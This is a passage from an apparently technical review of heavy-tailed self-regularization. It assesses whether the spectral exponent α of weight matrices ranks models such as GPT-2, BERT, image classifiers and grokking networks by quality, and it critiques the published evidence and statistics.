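| ᾱ (Martin and colleagues) | – | 3.82 | 3.97 | 3.81 |
| ᾱ (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 3.87 | – | 4.01 | – |
| Average α, weighted by log λ_max | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.85 | 3.73 |
| Log spectral norm | 2.54 | 2.58 | 1.99 | 1.92 |
| Weighted exponent α̂ | 9.62 | 9.74 | 7.67 | 7.17 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 29.9 | – | 19.4 | – |

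Martin and colleagues write that ᾱ "decreases with increasing model size" and give the three values in the first row. But ᾱ rises by 0.15 from medium to large, then falls by 0.16 from large to xl, ending only 0.01 below medium. GPT2-medium has 98 matrices, so lowering the exponent of just one by 1 would remove that difference. Martin and colleagues do add that the differences within the series are less noticeable than the difference between GPT and GPT2-small.

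The third row, the same norm-weighted average used to compare GPT with GPT2-small, supplies the missing value for the smallest model. It orders four of the six pairs of models correctly, with GPT2-large again out of place. A random ordering of the four models would do at least as well 9 times in 24.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the smallest model and GPT2-large with the same software and also tested both on text. GPT2-large is clearly better, predicting the next token correctly 43.9 per cent of the time, against 39.1 per cent for the smallest model, with a perplexity a third lower. Yet its mean exponent is higher, at 4.013 ± 0.091 against 3.865 ± 0.136.

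The difference between the two models' mean exponents is slightly smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.16 based on the variation between layers. That standard error treats the layers as a random sample from a larger set, but the average includes nearly all of a model's large matrices. To judge whether the two models differ, it would be more useful to know how much ᾱ would change if OpenAI trained the same model again from a different random start.

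The 100 small digit-reading networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained give a rough idea of how much retraining changes α. In each of the first five layers, α varied between networks with a standard deviation of about 0.25 to 0.4. If the matrices of GPT-2 varied by 0.4, independently of each other, retraining would typically move ᾱ by about 0.06 in the small model and 0.03 in the large one. The gap of 0.15 would then be a little over twice what retraining alone would typically produce, and the gap of 0.01 between medium and xl would be too small to be meaningful. This estimate is only approximate because it extrapolates from tiny networks to much larger ones. Still, the changes in ᾱ that contradict the expected ranking look at least as real as those that support it.

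The weighted exponent α̂ does better, ordering five of the six pairs correctly and missing only small versus medium. The log spectral norm does equally well. From medium to large, the average log λ_max falls by 23 per cent, while the weighted average of α rises by 2 per cent. The success of α̂ in this series therefore comes from the size of the weights, with almost no contribution from the shape of the spectrum.

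Two opposing changes are also not visible in the averages. Martin and colleagues report that as the models get larger, the peak of the distribution of α moves towards 2, but unusually large exponents become more common. They call the second change unexpected and suggest that the larger models could have learned from even more data.

That explanation is plausible, but if a large α means that a layer has unused capacity, ᾱ measures how fully a model has been trained for its size, not how good the model is. GPT2-large could be less fully trained for its size than GPT2-medium and still predict text much better, in which case choosing between them by ᾱ would select the worse model.

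### Fifty-one pretrained Transformers

Yang and colleagues tested far more families. They downloaded 51 pretrained language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and compared many measures that need no data. The main comparison used eight series:

| Series | Models in each | Chance of a perfect order at random |
|---|---|---|
| T5, DialoGPT, FlauBERT | 3 | 1 in 6 |
| GPT2, ALBERT v1, ALBERT v2 | 4 | 1 in 24 |
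| BERT, Funnel Transformer | 5 | 1 in 120 |

BERT is a Google model trained to fill in missing words, and ALBERT is a smaller relative that reuses the same weights in every block. FlauBERT is a French version of BERT, and DialoGPT is a version of GPT-2 for conversation. The eight series contain 31 models, and the Smaller BERT collection contains 24. Four models are in both sets, so the total is 51.

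For each series, they computed the rank correlation between each measure and the order of the models, then averaged over the series. They also counted how often each measure identified the best model. Shape measures did better than scale measures on both tests, and measures that combine the two, such as α̂, came in between. Measures from plain power-law fits, here α and the KS distance, did better than those from truncated fits. Stable rank was the only shape-related measure that did badly. It tends to be larger in larger matrices, whatever their quality.

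This is the best evidence that shape measures rank finished language models better than norms do, but it doesn't show that they rank them well. Yang and colleagues write that none of the measures had a particularly strong rank correlation. They also warn that results on downloaded models depend heavily on how well those models were trained, which they could not control as they could for the 360 translation models they trained themselves.

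The series are so short that chance matters a great deal. A measure unrelated to size would put a series of three models in the correct order one time in six. With three such series, it would order at least one correctly 42 per cent of the time. It would pick the best model in about 27 per cent of the eight series on average.

One can work out how far the average correlation would stray from zero by chance. For a series of n models in random order, Spearman's ρ has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/(n − 1). The average over eight independent series then has the variance

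(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/4) / 8² = 3/64,

and a standard deviation of about 0.22. An average correlation of 0.4 would therefore be less than two standard deviations from zero. The real uncertainty is greater, because the series are not fully independent. DialoGPT shares GPT-2's architecture, and the two ALBERT series are versions of the same models. Comparing many measures on the same eight series also makes the best of them look better than it is.

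The larger problem is that, for this comparison, Yang and colleagues assumed that larger and deeper models are better instead of using test scores. A measure therefore scored well if it fell as model size increased. The assumption is reasonable for most series of this kind, but it means that the number of parameters would have scored perfectly, and counting parameters doesn't require computing eigenvalues.

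To be useful for ranking, α would have to provide information that model size does not. For example, it would have to identify the better of two models with the same number of parameters, or a large model that is worse than a smaller one. The test cannot show whether α does this, because it leaves out pairs of equal size and counts ranking a smaller model above a larger one as an error, even when the smaller model is better in practice. It can show only whether a measure changes with size, and even that relation was weak.

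Martin and Hinrichs are more confident, writing that the average α "works very well as a model quality metric when comparing different transformer models". They add that for transformers the KS distance is often an even better measure than α. Their claim about the KS distance fits the finding that both were among the better measures in the eight series. But their claim about the average α is hard to reconcile with GPT-2, where it ranks a clearly better model below a worse one.

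### Width and depth in Smaller BERT

To find out why the correlations were weak, Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the Smaller BERT models, which form a grid of six depths, from 2 to 12 layers, and four widths, from 128 to 768. Their developers trained them partly on masked text and partly to imitate a single larger BERT model, so they have much more in common than the models in most families. The grid also includes models that differ in depth but have the same width, which the GPT-2 series does not.

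Yang and colleagues show two measures on this grid, both from truncated power-law fits. The KS distance was smaller in wider models and in deeper ones, as expected if a better fit means a better model. The truncation rate r was also smaller in wider models, but it was larger in deeper ones, so it ranked models of different depths in the wrong order.

The grid shows how a short series can hide a measure's mistake, though not that α would make the same one, since neither measure is α. In the BERT series, width and depth mostly increase together, so a measure that ranks models correctly by width but incorrectly by depth may rank the series well or badly, depending on which effect is larger. Yang and colleagues describe the BERT series as a "noisy subsample" of the grid for this reason. The GPT-2 series has the same limitation because each larger model is both deeper and wider.

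The KS distance may also succeed partly because larger matrices have more eigenvalues. The KS distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A matrix of width 768 has six times as many eigenvalues as one of width 128, which alone could reduce the distance by a factor of about 2.4 if eigenvalues behaved like independent draws. They don't, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it favors the ranking that counted as correct. Matrix size can't explain the trend with depth, because adding layers doesn't change the number of eigenvalues per matrix.

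### The pooled regression over image models

The broadest numerical support for ranking comes from a survey of image models in the 2021 study. Martin and colleagues fitted straight lines between test error and each of four measures, separately for each architecture and dataset, and then averaged the results. The table of averages covers 108 models from 17 architectures. All five datasets in the table are image datasets, although the accompanying text refers to both image and language models. The table also omits ᾱ. The only measures in it that use the exponent are α̂ and the log α-norm, and both depend on scale.

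The published table also contains impossible values. R² for a fitted line cannot exceed 1, and neither can Kendall's τ. Yet the published averages are close to 4:

| | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | α̂ | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean R², first preprint (2020) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of R², first preprint | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| "Mean R²", published (2021) | 3.90 | 3.85 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
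| "Standard deviation of R²", published | 9.34 | 9.36 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| "Mean Kendall's τ", published | 3.84 | 3.77 | 3.86 | 3.85 |

The values are consistent with someone averaging the summary statistics of the results instead of the results themselves. Statistics programs often summarise a column of results in eight numbers: the count, the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum, three quartiles and the maximum. The survey has 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, so the count would be 27. If the eight numbers average 3.90, they add up to 31.2, which leaves 4.2 for the other seven, or about 0.6 each, a plausible size for statistics of R². The standard deviation of one 27 and seven numbers near 0.6 is about 9.3, which matches the published figure. The same calculation works for Kendall's τ.

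This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, which aren't enough to recover the true averages. The first preprint by Martin and colleagues gives possible values, but the two versions may not cover the same regressions. In the preprint, the mean R² is 0.64 for α̂, 0.63 for the Frobenius norm and 0.55 for the spectral norm. With standard deviations of about 0.3, the difference between the first two is negligible. The mean squared errors of the fitted lines separate the measures more clearly, at 3.14 for α̂, 4.54 for the Frobenius norm and 9.62 for the spectral norm. But these errors vary widely between architectures, with a standard deviation of 23 for the spectral norm, so a few bad fits could account for much of the gap.

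The selection of cases limits the result further. Martin and colleagues included only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation with test error. Excluding small groups is sensible, but excluding groups in which a measure correlated negatively with test error hides failures that someone choosing a model would want to know about. The averages show how closely the points follow a line when it slopes in the expected direction, but not how often it slopes that way.

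### Comparisons between families

A user choosing a model usually has to compare different families. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare two image classifiers from different families and report their test scores. One is ResNet34, a convolutional network with 21.8 million parameters. The other is ViT, a transformer with 86.6 million parameters that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| | ResNet34 | ViT |
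|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| ᾱ | 3.380 ± 0.195 | 4.287 ± 0.231 |

The better model's mean exponent is higher by 0.91, three times the standard error of the difference. Unlike the gap within GPT-2, this one is too large to be explained by variation between layers.

Martin and colleagues had already noticed that language transformers have larger exponents than convolutional image networks, and took this to mean that the transformers were "substantially under-trained" for their size. As with GPT-2, that may be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose the better classifier. The architectures also differ in the size and shape of their matrices, which affects the fitted exponent even before training. One pair of models isn't enough to separate these causes, but it shows that a difference in ᾱ of nearly a full point between architectures can rank the models in the wrong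 order.

Martin and Hinrichs made the best-known comparison between families of language models, using the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B and Meta's Llama-65B. Only Llama had layers with exponents outside the range from 2 to 6. Martin had presented the two families earlier in Calculation Consulting's *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a set of workshop slides, under the heading "Detect 'Bad' Layers". Another slide lists both families among the large, well-trained networks that show heavy-tailed self-regularization.

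The exponents do not clearly favour Falcon, even by HT-SR's own standards. Llama has more of the supposedly bad layers, but Martin and Hinrichs note that it also has more layers with α near 2, the value they consider ideal. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how one summarises the layers. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 layers have α = 2.2 and the other 40 have α = 6.5, while every layer of a second model has α = 4. The first model ranks higher by ᾱ, where lower is better (3.92 against 4.00), but the second ranks higher by the share of layers with α between 2 and 6 (100 per cent against 60).

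Martin and Hinrichs give no benchmark scores with this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the model with the more regular exponents performs better. Even with scores, a single pair of models would be too little evidence, as it was for GPT and GPT2-small. A useful test would compare many families and account for model size and the amount of training data.

They suggest that the unusual layers give "suboptimal performance for the Llama-65b architecture", which compares Llama with a better-trained version of itself rather than with Falcon. Llama could outperform Falcon on every benchmark and still fall short of what its architecture allows. Testing this would require training the same architecture so that its exponents fall within the range, then checking whether it improves. The comparison does show that two widely used large language models can have very different distributions of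 α, which is a reason to investigate the unusual layers but not enough reason to prefer one model to the other.

### Newer open-weight models

The language models in these comparisons date from 2018 to 2023. Martin and Hinrichs report that larger and more modern Llama models give results similar to Llama-65B's, and refer readers to the WeightWatcher website for those results. If the pattern persists, layers with exponents above 6 may be a regular feature of the Llama family rather than a fault in one training run. For some newer families, including Qwen3.5, the available evidence uses a free-energy measure, whose values can't be compared with ᾱ.

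ᾱ is also harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A block in these models contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Because ᾱ gives every matrix the same weight, the experts can dominate it. If a block has 4 attention matrices and 64 experts with three matrices each, the experts supply 192 of the 196 matrices. Raising the exponent of every attention matrix from 4 to 8 would then raise ᾱ by only 0.08, although every token passes through the attention matrices and only a few tokens pass through any one expert.

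Separate averages for attention and experts would reveal such a change, but they would not be comparable with the single averages for GPT-2. The experts within a layer may also be unequally trained, since some receive more tokens than others. A ranking that included both mixtures of experts and ordinary models would therefore depend on how one averaged the exponents, whatever the models' quality.

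## What happens when data, learning rate and model size are varied on purpose?

Models from different developers differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference changed α. Researchers who train their own models can change one setting and hold the rest fixed. In these experiments, α sometimes tracks quality closely and sometimes correlates with it in the opposite direction from the one expected, depending on which setting they change.

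### 360 translation models

Yang and colleagues trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, using about 7,300 GPU hours. They varied the amount of training data, the learning rate and the width in one grid of models, and replaced width with depth in a second.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training samples | 160,000; 320,000; 640,000; 1.28 million; 2.56 million |
| Learning rate | eight values |
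| Width | 256, 384, 512, 768, 1,024 |
| Depth | 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 layers |

Each grid has 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 models, and 40 models belong to both. Every model trained for 20 passes through its data. Quality was the BLEU score on test sentences, and the generalization gap was the training BLEU minus the test BLEU. Yang and colleagues compared 28 measures, including some that need data, on three tasks.

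The first task compared five models, one for each amount of data, each with the learning rate and depth that gave the highest BLEU score. All six measures classed purely as shape measures, including α, were smaller in the models with higher BLEU scores. A random ordering of five models would match the BLEU ranking only 1 time in 120. But the six measures come from the same spectra, so their agreement is not six separate confirmations.

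For the second task, Yang and colleagues followed each of the 360 models through training and computed the rank correlation between each measure and BLEU. Shape measures mostly moved in the expected direction, but scale measures tended to move in the wrong one, with norms growing as BLEU improved. This is a fairly easy test, because BLEU mostly rises during training and so would correlate with anything else that changes steadily, even the number of passes completed. The test is harder when a model starts to overfit, so they also trained models without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network to limit overfitting. The rate r of the truncated power law followed BLEU in these runs too.

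In the third task, Yang and colleagues changed one setting at a time. Depth hardly affected BLEU, so they concentrated on learning rate, amount of data and width. Shape measures did particularly well when the learning rate or the amount of data varied, and for the amount of data several had rank correlations close to 1. Most also did well across widths. Scale measures mainly followed the generalization gap. Dividing them by the square root of the number of training samples made some of them much better at ranking models by test BLEU, but someone who has only the weights doesn't know that number.

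Reversing the norms' predictions would make them useful only if they were consistently wrong. Yang and colleagues reject this fix because norms correlated with quality in the other direction in earlier studies. They add that a theory is incomplete if a quantity it predicts will rise with quality sometimes falls. HT-SR is also incomplete by this standard, because they report that its measures can reverse among poorly tuned models.

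### Where α itself stood

The main result concerns shape measures as a group. Yang and colleagues name four of them among the best for tracking BLEU during training, and the ordinary α is not one of the four. The rate of a plain exponential fit had the highest median correlation, followed by the rate r of the truncated power law. The other two are the truncated power law's exponent and its KS distance.

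The two leading measures also depend on the scale of the weights, falling as the weights grow. If the weights grow while BLEU improves, that growth alone moves the rates in the predicted direction and the norms in the opposite one. Weight growth can't explain the whole result, since the KS distance and the truncated exponent also did well and don't depend on scale.

The most direct evidence for α comes from three smaller experiments in the same study. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained six-layer Transformers on Wikipedia text and on Reddit posts. In each experiment they varied the amount of data, and the better models had a lower mean exponent ᾱ. So α can reflect how much data a model of a given design has learned from. The experiments did not test whether α can also identify a better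 learning rate or architecture.

### Simpson's paradox

Combining groups of models can reverse a trend that holds within each of them, which is Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead:

| Learning rate | ᾱ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| moderate | 4.0 | 20 |
| moderate | 3.6 | 24 |
| moderate | 3.2 | 28 |
| very large | 2.8 | 4 |
| very large | 2.4 | 8 |
| very large | 2.0 | 12 |

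At each learning rate, BLEU rises by 4 points for every 0.4 drop in ᾱ, so ᾱ ranks the three models correctly. But all three models trained with a very large learning rate have lower exponents and lower scores than the other three. Of the 15 pairs of models, ᾱ correctly orders the 6 that share a learning rate and incorrectly orders the 9 that don't. The model with the lowest ᾱ has a BLEU score of 12, while the best model scores 28.

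The translation study had a similar result. When Yang and colleagues included models trained at 1.5 and 2 times the standard learning-rate schedule, the overall trend between BLEU and the shape measures they plotted could run opposite to the trends within groups, because the models with large learning rates had low BLEU scores and pulled the fitted lines towards them. Yang and colleagues say that one often has to keep such poorly trained models from biasing the results. That is sensible when studying good models, but a person choosing between downloaded models may not know that one of them was poorly trained.

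Martin and Mahoney found a clearer case in the networks from the 2020 contest, whose organisers wanted a single "robust and general" measure of generalization. The collection has 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 Network-in-Network models trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each group has a fixed depth, but width varies within the VGG-like groups. The group averages given earlier hide large differences, so the table lists each group's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with test accuracy, which HT-SR predicts will be negative.

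| Group | Layers | τ for ᾱ | τ for KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like 0 | 4 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| VGG-like 1 | 5 | −0.48 | 0.15 |
| VGG-like 2 | 5 | −0.52 | −0.82 |
| VGG-like 5 | 8 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| VGG-like 6 | 8 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| VGG-like 7 | 9 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Network-in-Network 2 | 13 | −0.74 | −0.83 |
| Network-in-Network 6 | 7 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Network-in-Network 9 | 10 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
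| Network-in-Network 10 | 10 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The exponent's correlation has the predicted sign in all ten groups, which would be very unlikely by chance, but its strength varies a great deal. A τ of −0.52 means that ᾱ orders about 76 per cent of the pairs correctly, and a τ of −0.10 means about 55 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The best result, −0.87, comes from a group whose listed settings allow only six combinations.

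Pooling across depths reverses the trend only in the Network-in-Network models. This version of the paradox is easier to avoid than the one in the translation study. Anyone with the weights can count the layers and compare only models of equal depth, but they can't read the learning rate directly from the weights.

Martin and Mahoney excluded every layer with an exponent of 8 or more from the average, because such a layer either fits a power law badly or looks random. This makes α look better behaved than it might otherwise. It removes unreliable numbers from the mean, but it also removes the layers that would count as the worst trained under HT-SR.

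### Corrupted labels against changed settings

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits and compared the effects of damaging the data with those of changing the training settings. In the first experiment, he replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels with random ones, in steps of 5 per cent, and left the test labels correct. He trained networks from three random starts at each of the 21 levels, for a total of 63 runs.

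In the second experiment, all labels were correct. Loftus varied the width (four values), depth (three), learning rate (three) and weight decay (five), and trained a model three times for each of the 180 combinations.

He judged each measure by its leave-one-out R², which is calculated by predicting each case's accuracy from a line fitted to all the others. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 or less means the measure does no better than guessing the average.

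| Measure | 21 levels of label noise | 180 combinations of settings |
|---|---|---|
| α of one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of that layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

The effective rank measures how evenly the total is spread across the eigenvalues. The exponent α predicted the effect of corrupted labels almost perfectly, far better than any norm did. When the settings varied, every measure was a weak predictor, and the simplest norm did slightly better than α. Loftus concludes that α is a diagnostic for data quality and not a general predictor of generalization.

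The contrast arises partly because small differences in accuracy are harder to predict. Fully random labels lower a network's accuracy from about 98 to about 10 per cent, whereas the 180 combinations all scored between 91.1 and 98.6 per cent. But range can't be the whole explanation, because the norms failed even when the range was wide, and Loftus also found weak results on CIFAR-10, where accuracy varied from 62.7 to 78.8 per cent as the settings changed.

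The second experiment also put α at a disadvantage in two ways. Loftus fitted the exponent with the Hill estimator to the top 10 per cent of a layer's eigenvalues. The narrowest networks have hidden layers 64 units wide, so their tails hold about six eigenvalues, too few for a precise estimate. He also pooled networks of different depths, and α had failed in the contest when depth varied. It might have done better among networks of the same shape. Still, the result shows that α is a poor guide when architecture and training settings vary together, as they do between most published models.

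Loftus also compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on fully shuffled labels. Both reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on their training data.

| First layer | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | – |
| Trained on correct labels | 2.1 | 98.3% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 3.5 | 9.9% |

The exponent ranks the two trained networks correctly, but the network that had only memorised noise still has an α within HT-SR's good range of 2 to 6. The values are probably one too low to compare directly with that range. For an untrained matrix of this shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 6.4 without the "1 +" in the Hill formula and about 7.4 with it, so Loftus seems to have left it out. Adding 1 gives 3.1 and 4.5, which are both still within the range. In a convolutional network, the corresponding values for one large layer were further apart,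 at 2.1 and 6.1.

Loftus used the relation to estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset. He trained networks with five known levels of artificial noise, fitted a line to the results, and applied it to a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled with real mistakes. The estimates were off by 3 percentage points when about 9 per cent of the labels were wrong and by 9 points when about 40 per cent were. Calibrating the method requires data and several training runs of the same architecture, so it could help someone check their own dataset but can't judge a downloaded model from a single set of weights.

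### Language models with a different normalisation

The models in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* are closer to current language models. Lucky Verma trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters on 1 million to 118 million tokens. Some used ordinary layer normalisation, and others replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, which squeezes each number in the network into a fixed range.

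Dynamic Tanh lowered ᾱ in nine of the ten combinations of size and data for which Verma compared the exponents, but it improved held-out loss in only five of the 15 combinations in the study. The worse model must therefore have had the better exponent in at least four of those nine cases.

The largest conflict came from the 3.78-billion-parameter models trained on 118 million tokens:

| | Layer normalisation | Dynamic Tanh |
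|---|---|---|
| ᾱ | 5.44 | 4.04 |
| Layers in the power-law range | 63% | 92% |
| Loss on held-out text | – | 27.9% higher |

The difference in ᾱ is 1.4, far more than the few tenths that separate most well-trained models, and it favors the model with the higher loss. Verma's explanation is that squeezing the numbers imposes structure on the weights that doesn't come from learning. The difference in loss falls just short of statistical significance after he corrects for the number of comparisons, but Dynamic Tanh made the loss worse at every model size with this amount of data.

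None of these models is well trained. The largest was trained on about 0.03 tokens per parameter, while a standard recommendation is about 20. The results therefore may not apply to well-trained models, but they show that a clearly lower ᾱ is not enough to identify the better of two undertrained models.

### Following α through training and into overfitting

Early in training, α usually falls as a network improves, but its later behaviour is less clear. Prakash and Martin (2025) studied this in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* using grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it does well on new examples. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, far longer than usual, and without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect.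 They call this decline anti-grokking.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, an extended version from 2026, adds a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The Transformer's test accuracy also rose and then declined.

| Stage | ᾱ, digit network | ᾱ, modular addition | Test accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 4.0 | 4.10 | 40% |
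| Best test accuracy | 2.9 | 2.02 | 97% |
| After the decline | 1.1 | 3.89 | 68% |

In both networks, the mean exponent ᾱ fell as test accuracy rose. After accuracy peaked, ᾱ kept falling in the digit network but rose in the Transformer, almost back to its value before the network generalized. The 2026 paper therefore describes the decline in accuracy as a departure from α = 2 in either direction. The digit network doesn't fit this description, because its ᾱ was as far from 2 at peak accuracy (0.9 above) as after the decline (0.9 below).

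In the digit network, the mean exponent was still 2.9 at peak accuracy and crossed 2 later, so a rule that stopped training at α = 2 would have stopped too late. Prakash and Martin attribute the delay to the small dataset. In the Transformer, the mean was almost exactly 2 at peak accuracy, but four of its eight matrices had exponents below 2, including two at about 1.6. In HT-SR, such values are signs of overfitting, yet the network did best on new examples at this stage. Prakash and Martin's explanation is that this Transformer overfits at every stage, which is consistent with the exponents but makes them a poor warning of bad test accuracy.

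The two versions differ on whether α drops below 2 before test accuracy falls. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the drop "directly precedes and coincides with" the fall in accuracy. The 2026 paper still calls α an early warning in places, but when describing the results it places the drop just after the fall, and it now treats α as a secondary signal.

Its main signal is now the correlation trap. To find one, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys the correlations between them. Any eigenvalue that still lies far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge must come from something other than correlation, such as a few enormous weights. After the decline, the first layer of the digit network had 7.5 traps on average, and the Transformer's matrices had almost five each. The 2026 paper reports none in either network before the decline.

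But traps can appear without a collapse. With a little weight decay, the digit network kept most of its test accuracy and its ᾱ stayed near 2, but three traps still appeared in its two main layers. The 2026 paper also reports traps and an unusual number of layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It suggests that these may harm the models unpredictably but doesn't test this, and the modular-addition result is a reason not to assume it.

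Other spectral measures may follow training more closely than α. Wilson and colleagues calculated a free energy from the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues and tracked it through the training of Pythia language models. They report correlations of 0.986 and 0.965 with test error. In their image networks, though, they set one constant based on when test error was lowest, so that version of the measure needs test data.

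These experiments rule out the simplest reading of α, in which lower is always better. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, written by proponents of HT-SR, also states that the best observed value "is not simply the smallest exponent".

### Does the theory apply only to well-tuned models?

Yang and colleagues give a general answer to results that reverse the expected trend. They write that HT-SR is meant to make predictions about state-of-the-art models, and that one can always create a reversal by training some models badly. For example, a badly tuned model trained on a lot of data might have a heavier tail than a well-tuned model trained on little data, but still translate worse.

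But this restriction doesn't match where α has worked. Martin and Mahoney believe most of the VGG-like contest networks were overtrained, since higher training accuracy often went with lower test accuracy, but α had the predicted sign in all six groups. Loftus got his best results from networks trained on corrupted labels, which would not normally be called well trained. His results were weak when he varied the settings of reasonably accurate networks.

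α tends to track model quality when the models share an architecture and differ in one respect, such as the amount or quality of their data, and this condition fits these cases better. α tends to fail when several things differ at once, or when one change alters the spectrum for reasons unrelated to learning, as Dynamic Tanh seems to. Tuning also matters, because very large learning rates caused the reversal in the translation study.

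A user who has only the weights and checks whether a model's exponents fall in the recommended range is using α to decide whether α can be trusted. A stricter range doesn't solve this problem. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) counts only values from 2 to 4 as well regularised and treats anything above 4 as undertrained and nearly random. The modular-addition Transformer would still pass this test after its decline, because its mean α was 3.89, although its test accuracy was 68 per cent.

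The quality of the power-law fit, measured by the KS distance, is another candidate. In the contest networks, a smaller distance went with higher accuracy in all four Network-in-Network groups, but the relation was reversed in two of the six VGG-like groups. Searching for correlation traps also requires only the weights, and finding many would be a reason for caution. Their absence is little reassurance, because the grokking networks had no traps while they were still memorising their training data.

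Information from outside the weights would help more. Developers may report the learning rate, the amount of data and the results of a search over settings. But those who do usually publish test scores too, so the user has less need for α.

The condition is easiest to meet when people compare versions of their own model, such as successive checkpoints of one training run or copies fine-tuned with different data. They know the architecture and settings, and most of these stay the same. They still need a few test scores to find out whether α rises or falls as quality improves, because the relation can reverse late in training. In He and colleagues' largest translation model, α rose late in training while the model improved slightly. In the modular-addition Transformer, α rose more, and test accuracy fell by 29 percentage points.

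## Why might heavier tails go with better models?

Training on more or cleaner data often lowers α, but the experiments don't show why. An explanation has to account for both why training produces a heavy tail and why a heavier tail should go with lower test error. The proposals range from an analogy with physics to small networks for which researchers can calculate the test error. Most explain the tail better than they explain its link to test error.

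### Phases of training and the analogy with physics

HT-SR began as a way of sorting spectra. Martin and Mahoney distinguished six phases, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* describes roughly as follows:

| Phase | Spectrum of the layer |
|---|---|
| Random-like | the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the whole histogram |
| Bleeding-out | some eigenvalues lie just past the upper edge |
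| Bulk plus spikes | large eigenvalues stand well clear of a random bulk |
| Bulk decay | the bulk has no sharp edge any more |
| Heavy-tailed | the tail follows a power law, possibly a truncated one |
| Rank collapse | many eigenvalues have fallen to zero |

The phases up to the heavy-tailed one are ordered from weights that look random to weights with strong correlations. A single training run doesn't have to go through them in that order. In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, the successive phases appeared in separately trained copies of the miniature AlexNet. A good network also doesn't have to reach the heavy-tailed phase, as LeNet5 shows.

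The analogy with physics concerns critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Near a critical point, the parts of a system become correlated over all distances and many measured quantities follow power laws. Very different materials share the same exponents, a phenomenon physicists call universality. If training drives a layer towards a similar state, a power law in its spectrum would be a sign that the layer has learned correlations of many sizes from the data.

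Martin and Hinrichs point out that researchers in physics and finance often model strongly correlated systems with random heavy-tailed matrices, knowing that the real entries are not independent. HT-SR models trained layers the same way, with the kind of matrices on which Martin and Mahoney had tested the fitting method. Where theory predicts an α between 2 and 3 for infinitely large matrices, fits to simulated finite ones give an α from 2 to about 6, and HT-SR bases its heavy-tailed class on this result. So the upper limit of the "well-trained" range comes from finite-size effects in matrices with heavy-tailed entries, although the entries of trained layers aren't heavy-tailed.

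The analogy doesn't explain why test error should be lower with heavier tails. HT-SR assumes that the part of a layer's learning that carries over to new data lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so that a heavier tail holds more of it. Power laws can also arise without a critical point, for instance when the data already contain a power law.

### SETOL and the ideal exponent

In their semi-empirical theory of learning (SETOL), Martin and Hinrichs try to derive the link between heavier tails and model quality. The theory gives a formula whose inputs come from the measured spectrum.

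They start from the student–teacher model, an old tool of statistical physics in which one network learns to imitate another. In SETOL the teacher is the trained layer T itself. The students are all matrices S of the same shape whose spectra have the same limiting form. The matrix R = SᵀT/N measures how well a student agrees with the teacher, and the squared quality of the layer is the average of the trace of RᵀR over the students. For wide layers, this average reduces to a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail,

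quality² = Σ G(λᵢ),

where the function G depends on the form one assumes for the spectrum.

Different assumptions give different measures of quality. Treating the tail eigenvalues as isolated spikes gives the Frobenius norm of the tail. For a layer with α near 2, Martin and Hinrichs use a model in which the quality is roughly the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. A third model, for α of 2 or less, gives the weighted exponent α̂.

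The plain exponent α enters only indirectly, because a heavier tail usually has a larger λ_max. That step works only if the scale of the weights is fixed, and it implies that better models have larger spectral norms. This was true of the contest networks when depth was fixed, but in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series the more accurate models had smaller spectral norms.

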